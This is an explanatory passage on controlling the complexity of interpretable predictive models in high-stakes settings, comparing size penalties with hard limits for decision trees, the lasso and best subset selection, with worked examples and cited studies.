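# Controlling model complexity to obtain interpretable models in risk-sensitive settings

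## What does a complexity setting do, and why does it matter when errors are costly?

A predictive model is a formula or set of rules that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, for example to estimate which patients will die in hospital or which borrowers will stop paying. An *interpretable model* is one whose own structure a person can read and follow, without a second model to explain it. Models with thousands of branches or weights are too large for anyone to follow in this way. Demand for interpretable models is strongest in *risk-sensitive settings*, such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone. People who build models for these uses commonly adjust a few settings, train the model, and repeat until it seems simple enough.

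Two models of the same task can differ greatly in size. In *Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality*, Haas, Maier and Rothgang (2021) worked with about 525,000 emergency and intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital. In one experiment, they trained decision trees to predict death from five facts that a patient can report on arrival: gender, ethnicity, type of insurance, language and marital status. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and every path through them ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. With no limit on their size, the trees reached around 433 leaves. The five facts allow only 480 combinations of answers, so a tree of that size comes close to having a separate leaf for each combination.

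The same researchers also built a list of 13 rules. Each rule pairs one answer with an odds ratio, which is the odds of death among patients who gave that answer divided by the odds among everyone else. To score a patient, staff average the ratios that apply. A single, English-speaking Black woman insured under Medicaid gets five ratios between 0.50 and 0.80. They average 0.64, well under the cut-off of 1.015, so the model rates her as low-risk. A nurse could check this calculation on paper. The list performed about as well as the trees, though neither did especially well. The 13 rules scored 0.69 on AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

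Using a smaller tree was not an easy solution here. A tree with at most two questions per patient has at most four leaves. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, print a four-leaf tree for heart disease that uses only serum cholesterol and ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace) and can be read at a glance. For the mortality task, however, Haas and colleagues needed paths of up to six questions before the results became stable and satisfactory, and by then the tree had about 60 leaves. Small trees can do better on other data. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), van der Linden, Vos and colleagues found that an eight-leaf tree and a tree with over a hundred leaves had roughly similar accuracy on ten thousand cases from the public Electricity dataset.

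### Settings, sizes and the two basic problems

In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) distinguish model parameters, such as the questions in a tree or the weights in a formula, which are learned during training, from *hyperparameters*, which the practitioner chooses beforehand. A *complexity setting* is a hyperparameter that affects how large or intricate the trained model becomes. The *realised size* is the complexity counted after training, such as the number of leaves or non-zero coefficients. In the hospital example, the depth limit of six is the setting and the 60 leaves are the realised size. That limit allows up to 64 leaves, and the actual number depends on the data.

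Realised size is in turn only a *proxy for interpretability*, a countable property used in place of measured human understanding. Experiments with users are needed to determine whether people understand smaller models better.

A builder can write the wish for a small model into the training problem in two ways. The penalised version, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses for rule lists and trees, adds a charge for size to the error:

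$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The constrained version sets a ceiling instead:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(f) \leq k$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models considered, such as all decision trees. The sum counts the training cases $x_i$ for which the model's prediction differs from the true outcome $y_i$, and dividing by $n$ turns the count into an error rate. The *penalty coefficient* $\lambda$ sets how much extra training error is acceptable for each unit by which the model shrinks. Rudin explains that at $\lambda = 0.01$, the procedure gives up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one unit smaller. The *constraint level* $k$ is a limit the model must meet, such as at most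 five leaves.

Suppose a four-leaf tree misclassifies 20 percent of the training cases and a twelve-leaf tree misclassifies 15 percent. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalised totals are 0.24 and 0.27, so the smaller tree has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.005$, they are 0.22 and 0.21, so the larger tree does. The preference changes at $\lambda = 0.00625$, which is the 0.05 difference in error divided by the eight extra leaves. Penalties are hard to use for controlling complexity mainly because the builder can't know this threshold before training both trees, and it would differ on other data. A builder who wants at most five leaves can instead set $k = 5$ in the constrained problem, although that problem is often harder to solve.

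The general formula in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes both a penalty and a constraint. Either can cover model size or other properties, such as monotonicity. A monotonicity rule might require, for instance, that predicted risk never fall as the number of missed payments rises.

In software, these ideas appear as named settings. The lasso is a penalty for linear models, which add up weighted features. An additive model is more flexible than a linear model because it gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up, sometimes with joint terms for pairs of features, called interactions.

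| Setting | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | The total absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes some of them to exactly zero | How many coefficients stay in the model |
| Maximum tree depth | The number of questions on any one path | The number of leaves, up to $2^d$ at depth $d$ |
| Leaf limit | The number of leaves | How long the longest path is |
| Minimum leaf size | How few training cases a leaf may hold | The number of leaves, up to the number of cases divided by the minimum |
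| Cost per leaf | How little an extra leaf may improve the fit | The number of leaves |
| Number of interactions | How many pairs of features get a joint term | How many single features appear, and how irregular their curves are |

Only the leaf limit fixes the number of leaves directly. Van der Linden and colleagues compared five ways of tuning trees on 109 datasets and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Tuning the depth or the minimum leaf size produced slightly larger trees, because neither setting directly limits the number of nodes.

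### Tuning for accuracy and tuning for readers

Size penalties help prevent overfitting, whether or not anyone needs to read the model. Overfitting occurs when a model fits accidents of the training data that will not recur, which a complicated model can do. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, describe the usual pattern, in which training error keeps falling as models grow more complex, while error on new data falls at first and then rises. Most learning algorithms therefore include a complexity term to keep error on new data near its lowest point.

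*Cross-validation* is the standard way to find the complexity setting with the lowest error. The practitioner splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the errors. Wright and colleagues do this for heart disease with 270 patients and 13 features. They grow a tree of 16 leaves, then prune it by minimising the training loss plus a penalty $\alpha$ for each leaf. The cross-validation error is lowest at $\alpha = 0.031$, which gives a tree with six leaves.

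The six-leaf tree is easy to read, but the procedure selected it for its predictions on new patients, not its readability, and 270 patients cannot support a much larger tree. In van der Linden and colleagues' tests on large datasets, CART, the standard tree method since 1984, kept gaining accuracy as the training data grew, and its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Someone who tunes for accuracy on that much data has no reason to stop at a tree that a loan officer can read.

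Tuning for readability starts from the needs of the person who must use the model, and accepts some loss of accuracy if necessary. Rudin and colleagues let the practitioner choose the constant in front of the penalty either by cross-validation or by the trade-off the user wants. Users seldom know what trade-off they want until they see the alternatives, so Karl and colleagues recommend working out the *Pareto front*, the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another. In the invented example, the four-leaf tree with 20 percent error and the twelve-leaf tree with 15 percent are both on the front. A nine-leaf tree with 21 percent error is not, because the four-leaf tree is both smaller and more accurate. Doctors or credit officers can compare the models on the front and decide whether five percentage points of accuracy justify eight more leaves.

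### Why risk-sensitive uses ask for readable models

Reading a model can expose mistakes in the data behind it. Besides the list of 13 rules, Haas and colleagues built a fuller model that also used diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Two of its rules concerned brain death, with odds ratios of 413 and 668. These should have been infinite, since every brain-dead patient should count as having died. The researchers traced the discrepancy to organ donors, whose records show the donor's death and then a second case, with a diagnosis of brain death, that ends in survival. The fuller model had 1,217 rules but was still readable, because each rule stood alone and only a few dozen applied to any one patient. Interpretability therefore depends on more than size.

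Reading a small model can also reveal faults in its logic. Anyone who reads the list of 13 rules can see that it lowers the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic patients and raises it by a ratio of 4.59 for patients of unknown ethnicity. A hospital can then ask whether it wants to set priorities on that basis. The same pattern would be hard to find in a tree with 433 leaves.

Small models also leave less room for clerical error. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that typing mistakes have sometimes determined the outcome. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5 percent of forms with five entries.

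Loan applicants also have an interest in how simple a model is. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, released data on home-equity credit lines for a public contest to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind. In the version of the data that *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses, half the borrowers fell 90 or more days behind, so guessing would score 50 percent. With only six conditions, a lender can tell a refused applicant which of them decided the case. But *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) argues that such short rules suit lending badly, because credit risk has several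 sides, such as past delinquency and the age of accounts, and a couple of rules are unlikely to rank applicants well.

A model must meet a higher standard when people need to contest its decisions than when they only need to be given a reason, because the person contesting a decision and the party defending it want different things. A lender that must explain a refusal can pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) tested after-the-fact explanations of standard algorithms on simple datasets and found them highly ambiguous, with no principled way to settle which was right. The paper predicts that models people can read directly will resist such manipulation better, but notes that no known research tests this.

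Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, or where a person can check and correct a model's output.

### Rudin's argument and the main reply

The alternative to a readable model is an unreadable one, a "black box", with a second model to explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case against using this arrangement for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a readable model with the same behaviour, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any explanation that people need must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes it in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

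An explanation that matches a model's predictions may still reach them in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. She adds that when something goes wrong, staff must troubleshoot both the original model and its explanation. She also holds that it is usually unnecessary to choose between accuracy and interpretability. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

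The main reply to that last step is that where a complex model does predict better, insisting on a readable one means more wrong diagnoses or bad loans, so an imperfect explanation may be acceptable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained three to five points of AUC. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compare a hypothetical diagnostic tool that errs 2 percent of the time but gives no explanations with a physician who errs 15 percent of the time but explains everything. They think most people would hesitate to trust the tool, but a patient might reasonably choose it for its lower error rate.

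This reply does not answer Rudin's argument about faithfulness, since better predictions do not make an explanation truer. Her claim about accuracy is empirical and is weakest for very small models. Rudin and colleagues concede that sparsity, meaning few active parts such as features or leaves, almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly at the extreme. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to a strict size limit than to interpretability in general. Rudin's policy proposals allow for this objection. The stronger proposal would bar a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and the weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

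### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit, transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, already entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

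Neither law sets a maximum number of features, rules or leaves, so a lender or hospital that wants a limit, such as five features, has to set its own. Ramachandram and colleagues note that most regulatory documents do not even specify how to evaluate an explanation.

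## Why does trial-and-error tuning give only loose control?

Someone who wants a readable model usually starts with a grid, a list of candidate settings. *Tuning Parameter Selection in Econometrics* (Chetverikov, 2024) describes the standard procedure for the lasso. Each penalty on the grid is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the grid might run from $1/n$ to $n$ for $n$ cases. The practitioner cross-validates the model at every penalty, then refits it on all the cases with the penalty that gave the lowest squared error.

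The practitioner counts the non-zero coefficients only then. If the model has 40 and the clinic asked for eight, the practitioner raises the penalty or moves the grid and starts again. With 100 penalties and the data split into ten parts, each round takes 1,000 fits. The calculation does not include the target of eight, so nothing in it steers the search towards a model of that size.

### A penalty sets a price for complexity

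A penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of complexity, but how much complexity training removes also depends on the data. Bergersen, Ahmed and colleagues (2012), in *Safe preselection in lasso-type problems by cross-validation freezing*, describe a common algorithm for fitting the lasso in which a feature gets a non-zero coefficient only if its association with whatever the other features leave unexplained is greater than $\lambda$. With the same $\lambda$, two features might meet this condition in one hospital's data and fifty in another's.

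The same value of $\lambda$ can also have different effects on the same data. If a builder predicting hospital charges switches from thousands of dollars to dollars, the squared errors grow by a factor of a million and the coefficients by a factor of a thousand, so $\lambda$ must be a thousand times larger to give the same model. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on how the loss is written. Chetverikov divides the sum of squared errors by the number of cases, while Bergersen and colleagues divide it by two. With 200 cases, a penalty of 0.1 in the first formula has the same effect as a penalty of 10 in the second. For trees scored by their error rate, a penalty of $1/n$ per leaf is weak, because it lets the tree add a leaf whenever that corrects more than one training case.

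Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured how much work trial-and-error tuning can take. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted its density, the share of weights that stay active, to be at most 50 percent. They tried a very low and a very high penalty, then repeatedly tested the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the range that had to contain the right penalty. They needed seven complete training runs to get the density within one percentage point of the target.

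| Run | Penalty coefficient | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The effect of changing the penalty varied widely. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.032, a factor of 32, lowered the density by 16 points, while raising it from 0.178 to 0.422, a factor of only 2.4, lowered the density by 15 points. The final value of 0.221 is of little use to anyone else, because coefficients rarely carry over to a different network or dataset. Ramirez and colleagues add that tuning becomes harder when a model must meet several requirements, because the builder must choose all the coefficients together.

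The experiment gives stronger evidence that searching for the target takes effort than that missing it does harm. Ramirez and colleagues write that the sparsest network performed worse because of its sparsity, but its training accuracy was 99.97 percent, the same as the densest network's. The sixth run had already met the limit. They did a seventh only to get close to 50 percent, and it ended half a point above.

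In another test, the researchers required a simple classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent, and tried 20 penalty coefficients between 0 and 100. A coefficient of 1 produced an average of only 54 percent. The next value, 2.15, produced 75 percent, but accuracy fell to 74 percent. A model exactly at the 70 percent limit was 84 percent accurate, 10 points higher. The coefficient that matched it was about 1.83, between the two values tried. The researchers accept that searching a finer grid might have found it.

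### Sizes that no penalty produces

Continued searching was enough in the digit experiment, but it won't help for some models, because no penalty leads to the size the builder wants. Suppose the best trees with one, two, three and four leaves have errors of 40, 38, 34 and 10 percent. Data can behave like this when two features matter mainly in combination. For example, if two drugs each work alone but cancel each other out when taken together, knowing whether a patient took one of them reveals little, and a tree needs four leaves to cover every combination. The table shows each tree's error after adding a penalty for each leaf, in percentage points.

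| Leaves | Error | Total at 1 point per leaf | At 5 points | At 9 points | At 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 | 45 | 49 | **51** |
| 2 | 38 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| 3 | 34 | 37 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| 4 | 10 | **14** | **30** | **46** | 54 |

The four-leaf tree has the lowest total at any penalty below 10 points, and the one-leaf tree at any penalty above 10. At exactly 10, both total 50, while the two-leaf and three-leaf trees total 58 and 64. The two-leaf tree has a lower total than the one-leaf tree only at a penalty below 2, where the four-leaf tree's total is much lower than either.

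A builder limited to three leaves would therefore never see the best permitted tree, which has an error of 34 percent. Tuning the penalty produces only a tree that exceeds the limit or a single leaf, which makes the same prediction for everyone and is wrong 40 percent of the time. All four trees are on the Pareto front, since each has the lowest error for its size. But on a plot of error against number of leaves, the straight line from the one-leaf tree to the four-leaf tree passes through 30 percent at two leaves and 20 percent at three, and the actual two-leaf and three-leaf trees lie above it. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule that a fixed penalty can reach only points on the convex envelope, the lower boundary formed by such lines.

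They also prove that the problem can occur when size varies smoothly. Their example, which they adapt from Degrave and Korshunova, is

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. We can think of $\cos x$ as the error and $\sin x$ as the size. As $x$ increases, the error falls and the size grows, so the best permitted point is the one where $\sin x$ equals $\epsilon$. With a limit of 0.5, that is $x = \pi/6$, where the error is about 0.87.

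The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ for some fixed $c \ge 0$. The second derivative of this function, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so the minimum must be at one of the two ends. The function equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the size is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the size is 0 and the error is as large as it can be. No coefficient gives a size of 0.5. Setting the slope to zero at $\pi/6$ gives $c = \epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, about 0.58 here, but with that coefficient $\pi/6$ is the maximum, not the minimum.

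Penalties do work when both the error and the size are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. For example, suppose we want to minimise $(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$. The penalised version, $(x-3)^2 + cx$, is lowest at $x = 3 - c/2$, so $c = 4$ gives exactly 1, and every other limit between 0 and 3 has its own coefficient. Similarly, the general proof by Ramirez and colleagues uses the fact that some coefficient makes the slope of the penalised objective zero at the constrained solution. A convex function is lowest wherever its slope is zero, so this solution also minimises the penalised objective, but the builder still has to find the coefficient.

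This guarantee only partly covers the lasso. The lasso's squared error and the total absolute size of its coefficients are both convex, so some penalty matches any limit on that total. But readers care about the number of non-zero coefficients, which is not convex. The lasso may therefore not produce the best five-feature model at any penalty, which is a reason to limit the number of features directly, as best subset selection does.

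These examples show that gaps can exist, but not how common they are. In the digit experiment, density fell steadily as the penalty rose, with no sign of a gap. But a builder cannot easily rule out a gap in advance, because that requires knowing the lowest error at sizes near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem.

### Why cross-validation keeps extra variables

Cross-validation selects the penalty that predicts best, and for the lasso that penalty is often too low to remove useless variables. The reason is that the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and $t$ is the coefficient that a feature would have without a penalty, the lasso coefficient is

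$$\operatorname{sign}(t)\,\max(|t| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Suppose a feature with a true effect of 5 also has $t = 5$, and a useless feature has $t = 2.5$ by chance. A penalty of $\lambda = 2.5$ removes the useless feature but also halves the real feature's coefficient. For any $\lambda$ up to 2.5, the squared errors in the two coefficients add up to $\lambda^2 + (2.5 - \lambda)^2$, and a lower total means better predictions. The total is 6.25 at $\lambda = 2.5$ and is lowest, at about 3.1, when $\lambda = 1.25$. The penalty that gives the best predictions therefore keeps the useless feature, with a coefficient of 1.25.

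Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed this effect in real data. For 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, they had the rate of vitamin B2 production and the activity of 4,088 genes. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples. They used the same order for every gene, so the shuffled genes stayed correlated with one another but lost any real connection to vitamin production. Cross-validation selected a lasso model that contained 14 of the shuffled genes.

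A higher penalty would not have solved the problem. As the penalty varied, three of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, but the other three did not. Any penalty low enough to include all six also included many useless genes.

Simulations in *On cross-validated Lasso in high dimensions* (2016) also suggest that cross-validation controls model size only loosely. The true model had four non-zero coefficients, but the cross-validated lasso usually selected between 5 and 30. Its estimation errors were still much smaller than those from a penalty set by a theoretical formula. The mathematical guarantees Chetverikov reviews for the cross-validated lasso also concern estimation and prediction error.

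To separate real variables from chance ones, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed fitting the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping only the variables that it selects in a large share of them. In the gene data, at least four of the six intact genes then stood out from the shuffled ones. All six did when the researchers also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene. Under certain assumptions, including that all useless variables are equally likely to be selected, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

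$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p}$$

where $p$ is the number of variables, $q$ is the average number selected from each half, and $\pi$ is the share of halves in which a variable must appear. With 4,088 genes, an average of 50 selected and a required share of 0.9, the bound is about 0.76. Later work, *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024), uses the stability of the selected set to choose the penalty itself, with as little loss of accuracy as possible. These methods limit false selections, which is a different aim from limiting size. If twelve variables are truly relevant, a clinic that asked for eight may still get twelve.

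### Flat curves and the one-standard-error rule

Cross-validation's error curve often lacks a single sharp minimum, which makes the size of the chosen model less predictable. Bergersen and colleagues simulated 200 cases with 10,000 variables, of which ten mattered. They kept the variables fixed and generated the outcome 100 times with fresh random noise. The number of variables in the cross-validated model ranged from 0 to 264. It was 20 or fewer in 38 runs and 80 or more in 17.

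In those 17 runs, the error curves were often erratic. Some had two minima with almost the same error but different sets of variables. Others were flat over a range of penalties or kept falling to the end of the grid. The signal in these simulations was weak and the variables were highly correlated within blocks, so the spread is probably wider than in easier problems.

In a survey analysis in the appendix to *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Estimate the Effects of Musical Practice* (2018), every model contained 19 variables, and the lasso chose which others to add. It added three with a slightly heavier penalty and 17 with a slightly lighter one. Both penalties gave an error within about one standard error of the minimum, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

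A common response is the one-standard-error rule, which *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces to 1984 work on regression trees by Breiman and colleagues. The practitioner estimates the standard error of the lowest cross-validated error from its variation across the parts, then takes the simplest model within one standard error of that minimum. If the lowest error is 0.200 and its standard error is 0.012, the rule selects the simplest model with an error of at most 0.212. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) shows that glmnet, a widely used R package for the lasso, marks both the lowest-error choice and the one-standard-error choice on its error plot. The method in *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026) normally takes the lasso penalty with the lowest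 error and offers the one-standard-error rule as an alternative.

The rule produces smaller models. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), they were half the size of those with the lowest error, but the paper warns that researchers know little else about the models the rule selects. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) reports that the rule can give uneven results when several sites fit a lasso together without pooling their data. In the baseline simulation, the rule raised one method's score for finding the right variables from 0.268 to 0.496, where 1 is perfect, but prediction error also rose somewhat. When the signal was weak, the score fell, and 98 percent of the selected models contained no variables.

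The rule also doesn't account for how large a model a reader can manage. Its tolerance comes from the uncertainty in the error estimate, which shrinks as data accumulate. Four times as many cases roughly halve the standard error, so the rule may select a larger model once a hospital collects more records, even though its nurses have no more time to read one.

### Budgets that do not bind

Even a setting with a name like "leaf budget" may not avoid these problems. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built trees in which a question can have three or four possible answers instead of two. They trained the trees with different leaf budgets on 21 datasets and counted the leaves that remained after pruning.

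| Leaf budget | Average realised leaves | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 | 0.827 |
| 16 | 18.3 | 0.835 |
| 64 | 20.3 | 0.836 |
| None | 20.7 | 0.827 |

Raising the budget sixteenfold, from 4 to 64 leaves, made the trees only about 50 percent larger. With a budget of 4, the average tree had more than three times as many leaves as allowed. A budget of 64 made almost no difference, because most trees would have stayed below 64 leaves anyway.

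The low budget failed to hold because training enforces it through a penalty on an estimate of the leaf count. Training by small adjustments needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but the number of leaves changes in whole steps. Park and colleagues therefore count branches according to the share of cases each receives. For a question that sends shares $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ of the cases down its branches, the effective number of branches is $1/\sum_b p_b^2$. If three branches receive 90, 5 and 5 percent of the cases, the effective number is $1/0.815$, or about 1.23. A reader would see three leaves in a tree with only that question, but the tree would use only about 1.23 leaves of its budget.

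Tuning did not correct for this. The researchers scored each candidate setting on balanced accuracy and its variability, without considering tree size. The selected budgets averaged 31, and the resulting trees averaged 20.6 leaves. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the budget as a way to trade size against accuracy within their method.

Their limit on depth, by contrast, was strict, so no path contained more than four questions. Total size still varied widely, with average leaf counts between 4 on one dataset and 77 on another. A strict limit controls only the quantity it applies to, so a builder has to choose the quantity that matters to the reader. Someone who checks one patient at a time may care mostly about path length, while an auditor has to read the whole tree.

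### The same settings on different data

Even if a builder finds settings that give a suitable model, retraining may change its size. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) used data on 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, to predict whether tumours would return in the same place. Tuning by cross-validation on half of the data gave a tree with a depth of four that used five features. When they repeated the procedure on all the data, with the same candidate settings, the tree had a depth of two and used two features, so a doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

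Many models of different shapes often predict almost equally well, so a small change in the data can change which one scores best. *Stable Variable Selection for Right Censored Data* (Walschaerts, Leconte and Besse, 2012) cites a leukaemia study in which researchers repeated an automatic variable-selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients. Only 2 percent of the repetitions gave the original model. Cross-validation selects only the model with the best score, so the reader doesn't see the others that scored almost as well, some of which might suit them better.

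Bertsimas and Digalakis propose training many trees and choosing one that resembles the trees from an earlier batch of data. With this method, the trees for the sarcoma data used the same features before and after retraining, and only one threshold changed. Across six medical datasets, the most stable trees were 38 percent more stable than the most accurate ones, but their average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate trees.

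### Accountability and soft preferences

Penalties also make it harder to notice when someone relaxes a requirement. In the earlier example, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.005 changed the preferred tree from the one with four leaves to the one with twelve. In a project's records, that change looks like routine tuning. If the hospital had written down a limit of five leaves, the builder would have had to raise it to twelve to get the same tree, and a colleague or an auditor could have asked why. Ramirez and colleagues argue on these grounds that penalties weaken accountability. Unlike a coefficient, a stated limit commits the builder to a specific level of complexity that anyone can check.

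A careful organisation could avoid much of this problem by writing down a limit, tuning a penalty in any way it likes, and rejecting every model that exceeds the limit. The accountability comes from the written limit. Training under a constraint is a direct way to meet that limit, without the repeated runs or the gaps. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may satisfy a requirement on its training data but violate it on new cases. This last problem does not affect limits on size, because a tree with five leaves still has five leaves when it is used on new patients.

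Penalties may still be the better choice for soft preferences, where a proxy has no clear threshold. The number of leaves is often such a proxy. If nobody knows whether doctors understand eight leaves better than ten, the evidence doesn't support a strict limit of eight, and a penalty or a choice among several models is more reasonable. A score that must fit on a pocket card does have a clear threshold, because the card has room for only so many lines.

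## How can a linear model or points score be held to a fixed number of terms?

The builder of a linear model can write a limit on the number of terms directly into the training problem. The oldest method of this kind is *best subset selection*, which statisticians have studied since the 1960s. It finds the linear model with the smallest squared error among all those with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients:

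$$\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\beta\|_0 \leq k$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of coefficients and $\|\beta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. A limit of $k = 5$ allows at most five terms on any dataset, whereas the lasso's $\lambda$ controls the number of terms only indirectly, as Thompson (2022) notes in *Robust subset selection*.

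Penalising the number of features instead of limiting it brings back the gaps described in the previous section. Tibshirani (2014) points out in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* that every solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem for some $k$, but the reverse is not true.

Best subset selection is difficult because there are so many combinations of features, such as about 186 billion ways to choose eight features from 100. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. For decades, standard software could not handle more than about 30 features.

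### Making the search practical

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, made much larger problems solvable with mixed-integer optimisation, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They give each feature a switch $z_j$ that is either 0 or 1, and add two conditions:

$$-M z_j \leq \beta_j \leq M z_j, \qquad \sum_{j} z_j \leq k$$

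A coefficient must be 0 when its switch is 0, and can take any value between $-M$ and $M$ when its switch is 1. The second condition allows at most $k$ switches to equal 1.

A solver first lets the switches take fractional values such as 0.4. This easier problem gives a lower bound, an error that no permitted model can beat. The solver then picks a switch, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats the process in each. It drops a branch when the lower bound there is higher than the error of the best model found so far. This procedure is called branch and bound. When the lowest remaining bound reaches the error of the best model, the solver has proved that model optimal. If the user stops it early, the gap between that bound and the best model's error is the most that the error could still fall.

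Setting $M$ too small can rule out the best model, while setting it too large weakens the bounds. With $M = 100$, for example, a coefficient of 2 needs a switch value of only 0.02, so a limit of five terms would allow 250 such coefficients in the fractional problem.

Much of the remaining progress in fitting models with a fixed number of terms came from faster solvers and computers. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that software became 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013 and hardware about 320,000 times faster, a combined speedup of roughly 200 billion. Their method found provably optimal models in minutes for problems with thousands of cases and hundreds of features. With 50 or 100 cases and thousands of features, it found near-optimal models in minutes but took hours to prove how close to optimal they were.

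Proving that a solution is optimal can be slow on medium-sized problems too. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, found that a solver usually needed an hour or more for 500 cases and 100 features. Even with a limit of three minutes per model, using ten-fold cross-validation to choose among 50 model sizes would take 25 hours.

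### Best subset selection against cheaper methods

Forward stepwise selection is a much faster way to get a model of a chosen size. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the fit. After five steps the model has five features, although another set of five may fit better.

Bertsimas and colleagues reported that best subset selection predicted better than both stepwise selection and the lasso. Hastie and colleagues questioned whether the simulated data in those tests had realistic signal-to-noise ratios. This ratio is the variance that the true model explains divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of $s$, even a perfect model explains just $s/(1+s)$ of the variation in the outcome. The earlier simulations used ratios of about 2 to 10, so a perfect model would have explained 67 to 91 percent. In the experience of Hastie and colleagues, 50 percent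 is rare for noisy observational data, and 20 percent, a ratio of 0.25, may be more typical.

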